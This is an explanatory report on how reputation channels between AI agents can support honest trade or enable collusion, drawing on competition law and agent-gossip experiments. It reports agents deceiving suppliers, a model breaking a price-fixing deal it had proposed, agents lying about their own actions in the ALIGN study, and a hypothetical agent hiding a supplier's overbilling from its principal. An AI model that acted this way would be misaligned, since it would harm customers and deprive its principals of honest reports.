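# Reputation Sharing Between AI Agents and the Risk of Collusion Against Customers and Principals

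## What reputation channels between AI agents are, and whom collusion can hurt

An AI agent is a software system, usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks with some freedom in how it does so. Agents already set prices, answer customers and negotiate with suppliers. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Agents of different principals often have no information about each other when they meet, so it helps them to share judgements about how others have behaved. A reputation channel is any means of sharing these judgements, such as free-text messages, scores or a public registry. Gossip is a report that one agent sends to others about conduct the recipients did not see.

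Reputation channels protect honest traders from cheats. They can also help agents collude, that is, coordinate in ways that benefit themselves at the expense of outsiders or their own principals.

### A log shared by rival shops

Suppose four online shops list the same headphones at $80, and each has a selling agent that can set prices and grant discounts. The agents keep a shared log of counterparties who caused trouble. The early entries are ones any shopkeeper would want, such as a buyer who cancelled his card payment after the parcel arrived and a wholesaler that billed for a full order but shipped only half. Then one agent adds that Shop D sold a pair for $68 to a customer who asked for a better price.

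Like the old entries, the new one names a party, describes what the party did and marks that party as unreliable. But the customer who paid $68 has nothing to complain about. The discount counts as bad conduct only for shops that want the price to stay at $80, and most of them had no way to know about it until the entry appeared. Now they can undercut Shop D for a month, or have their agents refuse it the stock swaps and referrals that shops trade with each other.

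*Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note for the competition committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), says that to coordinate, firms typically need a common understanding of the terms, a way to monitor whether everyone keeps to them, and a credible punishment for those who do not. The entry about Shop D supplies the monitoring, even if the shops never agreed on $80. Rivals can keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to one another, without any agreement or communication, which economists call tacit collusion. A log that exposes secret discounts gives them more to react to. Lawyers call sharing such information a facilitating practice, meaning that it makes a cartel easier to form, monitor or enforce without being one itself. It does this by reducing strategic uncertainty, a firm's uncertainty about what its rivals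 will do next. Competition authorities want firms to keep that uncertainty, because a secret price cut is most profitable when rivals are slow to notice it.

Language-model agents have come close to this in simulation. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has models run vending machines for a simulated year. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a round in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ran competing machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the models $1.50 a bottle, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Once the others had agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped its own price to $2.14. Any rival who checks can see the price on the front of a machine but not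 a discount offered in a private chat, so a shared log would help a cartel far more when discounts are private.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three newer models colluded, but all three deceived their suppliers: Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. The three competed in only four games, too few to show how often such agents would collude. The case for reputation channels is that they would let a supplier that lost goods to GPT-6 Sol warn other suppliers.

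The parts of the headphone story exist outside simulation, but only separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, found through talks with industry that by mid-2026 firms still rarely connected agents to one another by design. Major retailers run pricing agents that respond to competitors' live prices many times a day. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers. A log shared by the selling agents of rival shops is therefore a projection from current practice.

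### The layers of agent commerce

Agents that trade between companies rely on several layers of software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, provides tool access; *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) describes it as connecting data sources with tools that run on language models. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) carries messages between agents, letting those on different platforms find each other and hand over tasks. ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum-type blockchains, handles identity and reputation by giving each agent a public identifier and letting clients post scores about it. x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025, settles payments inside ordinary web requests.

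According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), MCP addresses what an agent can do, A2A addresses which agent should handle a task, and ERC-8004 addresses which agents deserve trust. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that MCP and A2A standardise how parties communicate but leave whoever builds the application to decide whether to trust the other side. This is a smaller problem inside one company, because the company knows where its agents come from. Between companies, Reid and colleagues note, trust has to come from a third party that vouches for the agent or from the agent's past behaviour, and a record of past behaviour can be manipulated.

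Two selling agents with an A2A connection can exchange the warning about Shop D in a plain message, and an inspector who watched only the public registry would never see it. A registry would not necessarily filter the warning out either, because the tags on an ERC-8004 score are free text, so an agent can enter "sold below list price" as easily as "late delivery". *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that the protocols as a group standardise connectivity, payment and identity but do not address allocation, meaning who ends up with which goods. Rules about how sellers may compete therefore have to come from outside the protocols.

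### Who speaks, about whom, and who can read it

Three questions are enough to sort most reputation channels: who speaks, about whom, and who can read it.

It matters who gives a rating, because a seller's competitor gains from every bad review, while a buyer who reports a late parcel usually has no stake in the seller's downfall. Often nobody can tell which of them wrote a review. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes registries and payment systems that anyone may join and that do not necessarily tie an agent's identity to a verified person or company. One party can therefore run many false identities (Sybil identities) and have them praise its own agent or criticize a rival's. Unlike a person who gossips, an agent may also be speaking for a principal who doesn't know about it. Reid and colleagues describe a gap between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets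 it when it runs. For example, an agent told by a shop owner to warn others about unreliable traders might include discounters, whom the owner may not have had in mind.

It matters both who a report is about and what it reveals about them. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), treats information as competitively sensitive if it reduces competitive uncertainty in the market and could influence other businesses' strategy. A rival's secret price meets both conditions, but the fact that a wholesaler delivered less than was ordered usually meets neither.

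The effect of sharing information also depends on who can read it. The OECD distinguishes disclosure that reaches consumers or investors from exchanges among competitors alone, and considers benefits more likely from the first. If shoppers could read the headphone log, some would see the entry about Shop D and go there to ask for $68. But public disclosure doesn't always benefit buyers. A Danish transparency initiative published the transaction prices of individual ready-mixed concrete firms in three regions, where buyers and every seller could read them. Average prices of the reported grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, and Denmark later removed the requirement.

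The answers give five main types of channel.

| Who speaks about whom | Usual readers | Legitimate use | Possible abuse | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers about sellers | Other buyers, often everyone | Avoiding bad sellers | Fake praise or fake complaints | Buyers and honest sellers |
| Sellers about rival sellers | Other sellers | Warning of fraud by a trading partner | Exposing price cuts to a cartel | Customers |
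| Sellers about customers | Other sellers | Avoiding fraud and bad debts | Common blacklists, uniform terms | Customers |
| Anyone about new entrants | The whole market | Caution towards unknown agents | Keeping out discounters | Entrants and customers |
| Agents about their principals or fellow agents | Other agents, or a principal | Reporting an agent's misconduct | Covering up, trading favours | The agents' own principals |

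The most familiar reputation channel is buyer ratings, such as the client scores in ERC-8004. Experimental systems can be broader. In ALIGN, a gossip system for language-model agents, every agent can read the judgements that witnesses post. Zhu, Lin and colleagues found that the group gradually shut out persistent defectors, but they warn that such a system could also ostracise people unfairly (*Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, 2026).

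Businesses kept records about customers long before AI. According to the OECD, Colombia's competition authority in 2016 examined "credit committees" in which competing notebook suppliers told one another their clients' names, purchase volumes and outstanding debts. The authority concluded that the exchange supported a cartel, even though suppliers have a legitimate interest in knowing who does not pay.

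A new entrant has a different problem, because it has no record. *Tempting the Agent* notes that a better and more mature reputation may bring an agent more requests and larger tasks, so a newcomer starts behind even if nobody criticizes it. If established sellers then jointly refuse to deal with it, competition lawyers call this a group boycott. Keeping a newcomer out can also hurt customers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how three French mobile operators coordinated to avoid low-cost offers until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market and forced them to launch cheaper brands. If the three had been able to keep Free Mobile out, their own subscribers would have kept paying higher prices.

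A channel can also change type without anyone redesigning it. The headphone log began with reports about customers and wholesalers, and one message turned it into a channel about a rival's prices. An auditor would have to read what the agents write in the log to notice the change, because the log's stated purpose would not reveal it.

### Customers and principals as victims

People who worry about agents colluding "against humans" may mean either of two quite different situations, which call for largely different remedies.

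An agent that colludes may be doing what its principal would like. If the headphone shops hold the price at $80, their owners earn more at shoppers' expense. Reid and colleagues single out collusion between pricing agents because it typically benefits the organisation that deploys the agent and harms consumers, whereas most of the failures they catalogue harm that organisation. A shop owner therefore cannot be relied on to prevent collusion, even an owner who never asked for it and does not know about it. Reid and colleagues conclude that a marketplace's shared rules must make monitoring compulsory for every participant.

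An agent can also work against its own principal. For example, a hotel's purchasing agent might notice that a laundry's agent is billing for sheets that never arrived, but leave this out of its monthly report because the laundry's agent has been giving it high ratings. The hotel would stop the arrangement if it knew, but it keeps paying because its main source of information is the agent hiding the problem. In their glossary, Reid and colleagues list agents that cover for each other under "coordinated deception."

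Some cases hurt both customers and principals. If Shop D's owner had ordered the discount to clear old stock, and D's agent stopped granting it to protect its standing in the log, the owner would be left with unsold headphones and customers would pay $80.

Idowu and colleagues cite a usual definition of collusion that is broad enough to cover all of this: a coordinated departure from prescribed rules or norms, for advantage at the expense of others. They count telling harmful coordination from useful cooperation among the open problems for AI systems. In a reputation channel, for example, four shops that refuse to serve a known card fraudster are also coordinating at his expense. They differ from a cartel in the conduct they punish, but nobody can tell what that conduct was from a score of two out of ten.

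Competition law is designed for cases like the headphone shops, where coordination weakens competition in a market. The hotel's loss involves no such coordination. Its human counterpart is the case of a purchasing manager who takes favours from a supplier, which the law deals with mainly through rules on agency, employment and bribery.

### Section 1 and Article 101

In the United States, the central provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Each of these requires at least two separate parties acting together, so a firm that follows a rival's price rise with no understanding between them does not breach section 1. Some agreements, above all price fixing between competitors, are illegal per se, which means that once the agreement is proven, the defendants cannot defend it as harmless or reasonable. Most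 other restraints fall under the rule of reason, where the court weighs harms and benefits in the particular market. An agreement among the shops to charge $80 would be illegal per se. Without proof of such an agreement, courts would normally judge the log alone under the rule of reason.

The European Union's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements between undertakings (roughly, businesses), decisions by their associations, and concerted practices, where these restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. A concerted practice is knowing cooperation between competitors that falls short of an agreement but that the law treats the same way. Here too there are two levels, since a restriction by object is unlawful by its nature, while a restriction by effect is unlawful only if it has actual or likely harmful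 effects. These levels are close to the American ones but not identical, because Article 101(3) allows firms to argue, at least in principle, that the benefits of even a restriction by object justify it.

Both provisions therefore require some form of coordination, but software can produce high prices without any coordination that a court would recognise. The CMA says that when algorithms merely react to one another in predictable ways, the equivalent UK prohibition applies only to the extent that the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. It adds that it may be able to address the resulting harm through a market investigation, which does not require it to find an agreement or concerted practice.

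Agents that share a reputation log exchange messages, which puts them in a different legal position from pricing programs that only watch each other's posted prices. Competition lawyers use the term "information exchange" when commercially relevant information passes between competitors, and the OECD's definition includes information that travels through intermediaries, platforms or automated tools. The company that runs the log might count as the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a common third party. An investigator could read the entry about Shop D, whereas purely tacit collusion would leave no messages to read. It is less clear what the entry would prove about the four shops if no person at any of them wrote or saw it.

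## How gossip and ratings work among AI agents

An agent dealing with a shop for the first time can treat it according to how the shop treated others. Economists and biologists call this indirect reciprocity, in which one party helps another for having helped someone else. Unlike direct reciprocity, in which two parties repay each other, it doesn't require them to meet again, which agents in a large open market may never do. It only requires that reports of conduct reach the next partner. Indirect reciprocity is the main theoretical argument for giving agents a way to share reputations.

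### The repeated donation game

Researchers study indirect reciprocity with a simple game. In each round, two players meet, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or refuse, in which case neither gains or loses anything. In the next round, the two switch roles and face new partners, and no pair meets twice. For example, a seller might spend one dollar (c) on careful packing that saves the buyer three dollars (b) in breakages. Everyone does better if everyone gives, but each donor saves c by refusing, and the recipient never gets a chance to repay a donor who gives.

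How much players care about the future also matters. The discount factor, γ, is what one unit in the next round is worth now. At γ = 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now.

Suppose that every recipient truthfully reports to everyone what the donor did, and that players give to anyone with a clean record and refuse anyone who has ever refused. A donor who always gives pays c now, receives b next round, pays c again the round after, and so on. Today that stream is worth

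−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

A donor that refuses saves c now, but nobody gives to it again and it has no reason to give, so its total is 0. Giving is at least as good as refusing when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. With c = 1 and b = 3, the threshold is one third. At γ = 0.9, each round of giving followed by a round of receiving is worth −1 + 2.7 = 1.7, and the whole stream totals about 8.9. At γ = 0.2, the two rounds are worth −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so a selfish donor refuses.

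Cooperation breaks down if everyone knows which round is the last. The donor in that round refuses because no later round can reward good behaviour. The donor in the round before then has no reward to expect either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Zhu and colleagues prove that refusing in every round is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of play in which no player would gain by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs.

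Cooperation also fails if only the donor and the recipient see what happened. A recipient who is refused will not meet the donor again, and the donor's later partners don't know about the refusal. The proof assumes that players react only to public information. Without that assumption, a refused recipient could begin refusing its own partners. The refusals might eventually reach the first offender, but many innocent players would suffer first.

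Public reports make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. If everyone ignores the reports and refuses to give, no single donor gains by giving, so universal refusal is still an equilibrium. A small bribe would also be enough to corrupt a report. A recipient's report affects the donor's future but not the recipient's own, so in the proof the recipient earns the same whether it lies or tells the truth. A donor that had just saved a dollar by refusing could offer the recipient ten cents for a good report, and both would gain.

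A record that shows only who gave and who refused also makes a donor that refuses a known cheat look like a cheat. Theorists have proposed rules for judging donors that take the recipient's reputation into account too. Agents that share written messages can instead state the reason for the refusal.

### ALIGN, a gossip system for language-model agents

Zhu and colleagues built ALIGN to test whether language-model agents would sustain cooperation through gossip. Each interaction has an actor who chooses an action, a witness who sees it, and an audience of all the other agents, who do not see it. In the donation game, the donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness. Every agent has an action module and a gossip module that both run on a language model.

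A round begins when the program pairs two agents. The donor's action module reads the rules, the donor's own history and the public log of past messages, then returns a choice and a short justification. After the recipient learns the choice, its gossip module picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of fewer than 150 words, which stays in the log permanently. Both agents also record reflections, which they can read in later rounds. An audience member that later meets the donor can look up what earlier recipients wrote.

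The tone conveys a judgment of the reported behaviour. For example, after an agent named Max had refused several times, a recipient running on DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote that such behaviour must be "harshly criticized to discourage future exploitation".

The instructions tell every agent to maximise its own long-run payoff and never tell it to cooperate. They also tell donors that the recipient's message may affect how others later treat the donor, and they suggest using the log to judge partners. The experiments therefore show that agents can use a reputation system when someone explains it to them, but not that they would invent one.

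In the main experiment, nine agents played 36 rounds with c = 1, b = 5 and γ = 0.99, far above the threshold of 0.2. The agents believed the game would go on indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with five random seeds each. They also replaced the written messages with a single digit, 1 or 0, once with an agreed meaning (1 for approval, 0 for a warning) and once without. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the donor gave.

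| Model | No gossip | Written gossip | Digit, agreed meaning | Digit, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 99 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 100 | 87 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 81 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 56 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 36 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 47 | 26 |

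Six of the eight models never gave when there was no gossip, but all eight gave in most rounds when there was. The figures for the bottom three are rough, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points. All eight date from 2024 or 2025, so they are well behind the agents companies can deploy today.

An agent may cooperate often without trying to protect its reputation. The theory predicts that donors will stop giving when γ falls below 0.2. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave in none of the rounds at γ = 0.1, in 80 per cent at γ = 0.5 and in all of them at γ = 0.99. GPT-4o Mini gave in every round even at γ = 0.1, and in 96 per cent of rounds when it had gossip but knew when the game would end. It seems to give whatever the incentives, so its 99 per cent is weak evidence that gossip encourages giving. The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly followed the incentives,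 and they almost never gave when they knew which round was the last.

In a second experiment, which is closer to commerce, six sellers choose between high and low quality, and six buyers choose between an expensive customised product, a cheap standard one and no purchase. When a seller gets a customised order, delivering low quality earns the seller 3 and the buyer 0, while delivering high quality earns the seller 2 and the buyer 3. The buyer then posts a public review. With DeepSeek's reasoning model, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11 to 99 per cent and the share of customised purchases from 8 to 95 per cent, and both sellers and buyers earned more. With GPT-4o Mini, reviews made little difference to the agents' combined earnings.

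### Defectors, liars and one-digit signals

Zhu and colleagues also added hostile agents. One always refused to give and posted nothing, but the group still shut it out because its victims reported it.

Another test added two attackers who never gave anything, praised each other and posted false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. The more capable agents compared the messages with their own experience and discounted the false complaints. But these attackers were easy to catch, since any agent due to receive something from them got nothing. A pair that treated most partners well and lied only about a chosen rival would leave much less evidence, but the experiment did not test this.

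Ordinary agents posted false reports too, although nobody had told them to. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. Another, running on Qwen3, falsely accused a donor of refusing and advised everyone not to cooperate with it. In an online market, a report like that could make an honest seller lose its customers.

Zhu and colleagues ran a version in which donors could also report their own actions, truthfully or not, and this did more damage to cooperation. DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini still cooperated more than 90 per cent of the time and were almost always honest. But cooperation fell from 94 to 15 per cent for LLaMA 4 Maverick, from 73 to 22 for Kimi-K2, and from 69 to 0 for Qwen3, because donors often refused to give and then claimed they had. One Qwen3 donor reasoned that conflicting reports would leave later agents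 unsure whom to believe.

In the one-digit test, the agents most needed a shared understanding of the signal, which ordinary language already gives them. When the digit had no agreed meaning, cooperation collapsed in several models, and o4-mini fell from 98 to 20 per cent. One of its donors explained that signals nobody knows how to read cannot enforce anything. When everyone knew what 1 and 0 meant, four models gave less often than with written gossip, but none of these drops was much larger than its statistical error, and the other four did as well or better. These results support a narrower claim than Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that simple signals cannot replace language.

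### RepuNet and the value of first-hand experience

Gossip matters much less in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The paper's system, RepuNet, has 20 agents running on GPT-4o Mini, some instructed to care about the group and others to care about themselves. After each encounter, an agent updates a written opinion of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to stay in contact. It can also gossip about the partner to other agents.

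Ren and colleagues ran three scenarios five times each: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. Cooperation reached 93, 85 and 98 per cent with the full system, compared with 9, 19 and 17 per cent without it. Removing only gossip lowered cooperation by just two to four percentage points. When agents could gossip but kept no reputations, cooperation fell to between 26 and 46 per cent.

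RepuNet probably differs from ALIGN because its agents can meet the same partner again and drop a bad one, so they rely mostly on their own experience. ALIGN's donation game rules out repeat meetings, so gossip is the only source of information about a partner. Markets lie in between. A shop has little need for gossip about a wholesaler it orders from every week, but it depends on others' reports when choosing a new supplier.

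About 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive. This may reflect the underlying model's politeness, and it would be a drawback in a channel meant to warn people. Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet relies on agents that are altruistic from the start. They instruct all their own agents to be selfish.

### Ratings on a public blockchain

Both systems ran in simulations whose designers controlled who could speak, whereas ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agent identity and reputation, lets almost anyone post a rating. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries, one each for identities, client feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. Security is meant to increase with the stakes, from ordering a pizza to a medical diagnosis. The first two registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Xiong and colleagues found no working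 version of the third on the blockchains they studied up to May, so agents' reputations there depended on client ratings alone.

A feedback record identifies the agent and the client's address and gives a score with up to two free-text tags. The score can be any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸, with up to 18 decimal places. The client can also link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment or a reference to the task, but the registry does not check it. Clients can withdraw a rating, which marks it as withdrawn without deleting it. Anyone can reply to a rating.

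The only rule the registry enforces against manipulation bars an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating the agent. The rule applies to blockchain addresses rather than people, so an owner can get around it by moving a little money to a new address and posting from there.

The registry has no official overall score either. Whoever consults it chooses which clients and tags to include, and gets back the average. Xiong and colleagues found that the numbers often do not measure the same thing. Under the tag "review", some clients rated out of 5 and others out of 100, while records tagged "revenues" held dollar amounts averaging about 1,640. The problem is similar to that of ALIGN's digits when they have no agreed meaning.

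Averages are also easy to move when scores have no practical limit. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would help only partly, because most agents have few ratings. If an agent has two ratings that average 85, one more rating of 100 raises its average to 90. On all three blockchains, one top rating was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90.

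Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Ratings with no payment proof or task reference | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
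| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A fake rating costs little even compared with the small sums these agents handle. Among the agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments, the median had received 70 cents, about 259 times the price of a rating.

To find Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's address to whoever first funded it and grouped addresses with a common source. This method can flag innocent people, since two strangers may have received their first coins from the same exchange. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) therefore describes the flagged reviewers as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns". The percentages are best read as estimates of suspicious activity.

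Some of the groups acted in ways that are harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of those addresses did nothing else afterward. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings there.

A claimed proof of payment did not separate good ratings from bad. On Base, reviewers flagged by Xiong and colleagues wrote 92.6 per cent of the ratings that came with such a claim and the same share of those with no evidence. A link to a payment is of little use if nobody checks it, and a seller can make a real payment to itself.

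Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings on Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points, and by nearly 16 points for agents that advertised a service. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered scores by a median of 9 points. The drop could be sabotage, but many ratings there look automated and use the same few scores, so it may also be a side effect of mass posting.

Xiong and colleagues say they did not establish whether manipulated scores led to financial losses. Only 3 to 15 per cent of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. Many of the rest were empty placeholders, which suggests that much of the rating activity had little to do with trade. The stakes may be growing, though. The three blockchains had about 173,000 registered agent identities in May, and Zhang and colleagues put the number across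 blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026.

### Why gossip worked in the laboratory and ratings failed in use

ALIGN's program gave each agent one fixed name and accepted reports only from agents that had taken part in the interaction. In the main experiment, it also collected exactly one report per donation. ERC-8004 guarantees none of these conditions. ALIGN's agents had to spot occasional lies among mostly first-hand reports, whereas a reader of the registry on Base may find no first-hand reports.

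Cheap identities also undermine the theory. The threshold γ ≥ c/b assumes that a player who refuses to give carries a bad record forever. Suppose instead that the player can return under a new name for ten cents, and that others give to newcomers. With c = $1 and b = $3, the player pays ten cents instead of a dollar and still receives $3 in the next round. Refusing is then the better choice no matter how much the player values the future, unless a new name costs about as much as giving. The group could protect itself by distrusting all newcomers, but this would hurt honest ones, and competitors who did it jointly could be running a group boycott.

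Zhang and colleagues propose a different system, in which each agent sets a limit, in money, on how much it trusts each agent it has dealt with. A payment goes through only if a chain of these trust links can cover it. False identities can vouch for one another without limit, but they cannot increase the amount that honest agents have put at risk.

The designers of these systems acknowledge many of the gaps. Zhu and colleagues write that real agents may have private channels and unequal abilities, and that their population may change. They add that their agents may have cooperated partly because the models had picked up ideas about gossip and punishment from human text. Each agent also had to read the entire log, which would not work in a large market, so they suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. De Rossi and colleagues list Sybil manipulation as a risk in the standard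 and expect outside services to filter and weigh the ratings. Xiong and colleagues report that the services meant to judge the reviewers did not yet exist. Their proposals, which include fixed scales, medians instead of averages and proof of a real transaction, are untested.

A few established sellers with a private log would have most of what ALIGN supplied. The four headphone shops know one another by name, each can describe its own dealings, and none could easily start again under a new name without losing its customers. Gossip may therefore work better among a few rivals than ratings do for shoppers in an open market. Giving in the donation game harms nobody outside the group, but rival shops could praise one another for keeping the price at $80, at their customers' expense.

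## How shared reputation can sustain a cartel

Rival shops that want to hold the price of headphones at $80 have much the same problem as the donors in the donation game. Together they earn most if they all keep to the price, but each earns more if it alone gives secret discounts. Reports about past conduct kept ALIGN's agents giving because a selfish act left an agent worse off later, and such reports can sustain a cartel for the same reason.

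The full argument has three premises.

1. A cartel lasts only if its members share an understanding of what they should charge, can detect cheating, and can credibly punish it.
2. A reputation channel can tell every member that someone has cheated, and whom to punish.
3. A reputation channel can enforce any conduct that its users choose to praise or condemn, including keeping to a high price.

If all of this is true, sellers who condemn discounts can run a cartel through the same channel that honest traders use to avoid cheats. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that colluding firms must be able to detect secret price cuts and retaliate against them, and he focused mainly on detection. A simple calculation shows how much a cartel gains from faster detection.

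### How fast news of a discount has to travel

Suppose two shops each earn 10 per period while both charge the high price. A shop that secretly cuts its price takes the other's customers and earns 20 per period. After k periods the other shop finds out, and from then on they compete so hard that both earn 0. As before, γ is what one unit of money in the next period is worth now. Colluding forever is worth 10/(1 − γ). Cheating is worth

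20 + 20γ + … + 20γᵏ⁻¹ = 20(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

Colluding is at least as good as cheating when 10 ≥ 20(1 − γᵏ), which simplifies to γᵏ ≥ 1/2. With four shops, a cheat could take the whole market and earn 40, so the condition becomes γᵏ ≥ 3/4.

| Periods before discovery (k) | Lowest γ that sustains collusion, two shops | Four shops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

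At γ = 0.95, two shops can hold the high price if rivals detect a price cut within 13 periods, and four shops can do so if rivals detect it within 5. A log that shortened the detection delay from 30 periods to one would make collusion possible where it would otherwise collapse.

A log shortens the delay partly by pooling what the shops hear. If each of Shop D's three rivals has a 5 per cent chance of hearing about the discount in a given week, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one of them does, and the others then learn of it from the log.

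Interest alone would rarely make shops impatient enough for these delays to matter. At 10 per cent a year, a payment due in about seven years is worth half as much as the same payment today, so two shops could collude even if a discount stayed secret for years. Delays matter more when the arrangement may end soon anyway. If there is a 5 per cent chance each week that the manufacturer will discontinue the headphones, the weekly γ is at most 0.95, and two shops need to learn of a discount within 13 weeks to sustain collusion.

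The calculation also assumes a harsh punishment. A cartel with milder punishments must detect cheating sooner. If a shop earns C per period by colluding, D by cheating undetected and P after discovery, the general condition is γᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P). Suppose the two shops still earned 5 each per period after discovery. The right-hand side would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, and at γ = 0.95 they would have 7 periods to detect cheating instead of 13.

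The cartel also needs accurate reports. If there is a 5 per cent chance each period that a false report starts a permanent price war, the value of colluding at a discount factor of γ = 0.95 falls from 200 to about 103.

### The Sugar Institute

American sugar refiners built a system of this kind through their trade association, the Sugar Institute, the subject of an antitrust case that reached the Supreme Court in 1936. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, studied detailed notes of the refiners' weekly meetings. The Institute raised prices without fixing either prices or output. It made the refiners' business practices uniform, so that price cuts were easier to see. Genesove and Mullin's *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* describes how the Institute set out these rules in a Code of Ethics and enforced them.

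Uniform terms help a cartel detect discounts, which can take many forms. If every refiner charges the same fee for storage, a customer who pays no fee has plainly received a discount. When refiners set their own fees, rivals can't tell a discount from a different way of doing business.

The rules gave the refiners a common understanding without a common price, and a log could do the same for selling agents. Every reader of an entry that pairs "sold below list price" with a bad score learns that the other shops expect sellers to keep to the list price, so the agents wouldn't need to discuss $80.

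Rules still leave room for disputes. The refiners used their meetings to interpret and adapt the agreement, to keep anyone from mistaking a firm's independent action for cheating, and to decide whether someone had cheated. Agents could do this within seconds. Shop D's agent might reply that the $68 pair had a scratched case, and the others might drop the matter. A score of two out of ten can't include such an explanation, so a cartel would probably prefer a free-text log to a numerical registry.

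Refiners did cheat, but Genesove and Mullin found that cheating led to only limited retaliation, contrary to established theories of collusion. The finding counts against the idea that a cartel can survive only by threatening a ruinous price war. It also fits the calculation above, in which a mild punishment can be enough if cheating is discovered quickly. However, we can't tell from the meeting notes how the refiners would have fared without the Institute.

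### Why a seller would tell the truth

In the theory behind ALIGN, a recipient who reported a refusal earned the same whether it lied or told the truth. A shop that reports a rival has more at stake. If Shop D's discounts are taking its customers, the shop wants the discounts to stop, and an entry in the log may stop them.

The shop might also accuse Shop D falsely. The temptation to do so depends on the punishment. If the cartel answers every accusation with a general price war, the accuser loses profits too. If the others only stop swapping stock with Shop D and sending it referrals, the accuser loses little and may gain some of Shop D's customers. Punishing only the accused shop costs the others less, which makes the threat more believable but also makes false accusations more attractive. This punishment may also be too weak to deter discounting. If discounts earn Shop D an extra 10 per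 period and the lost referrals cost it 4, Shop D will keep discounting.

Honest agents can also pass on false reports. A shopper who wants a better price from Shop B may falsely claim that Shop D offered $68. Shop B's agent could ask for a copy of the offer, but the shopper can fake one.

Cartel members can also report on themselves. In the lysine cartel of the early 1990s, producers of the animal feed additive sent their sales volumes to a manager at Ajinomoto, who compiled them into scorecards for the cartel's meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from companies that had sold less. A company could have hidden extra sales by leaving them out of its report, so it is not obvious why such a system would work.

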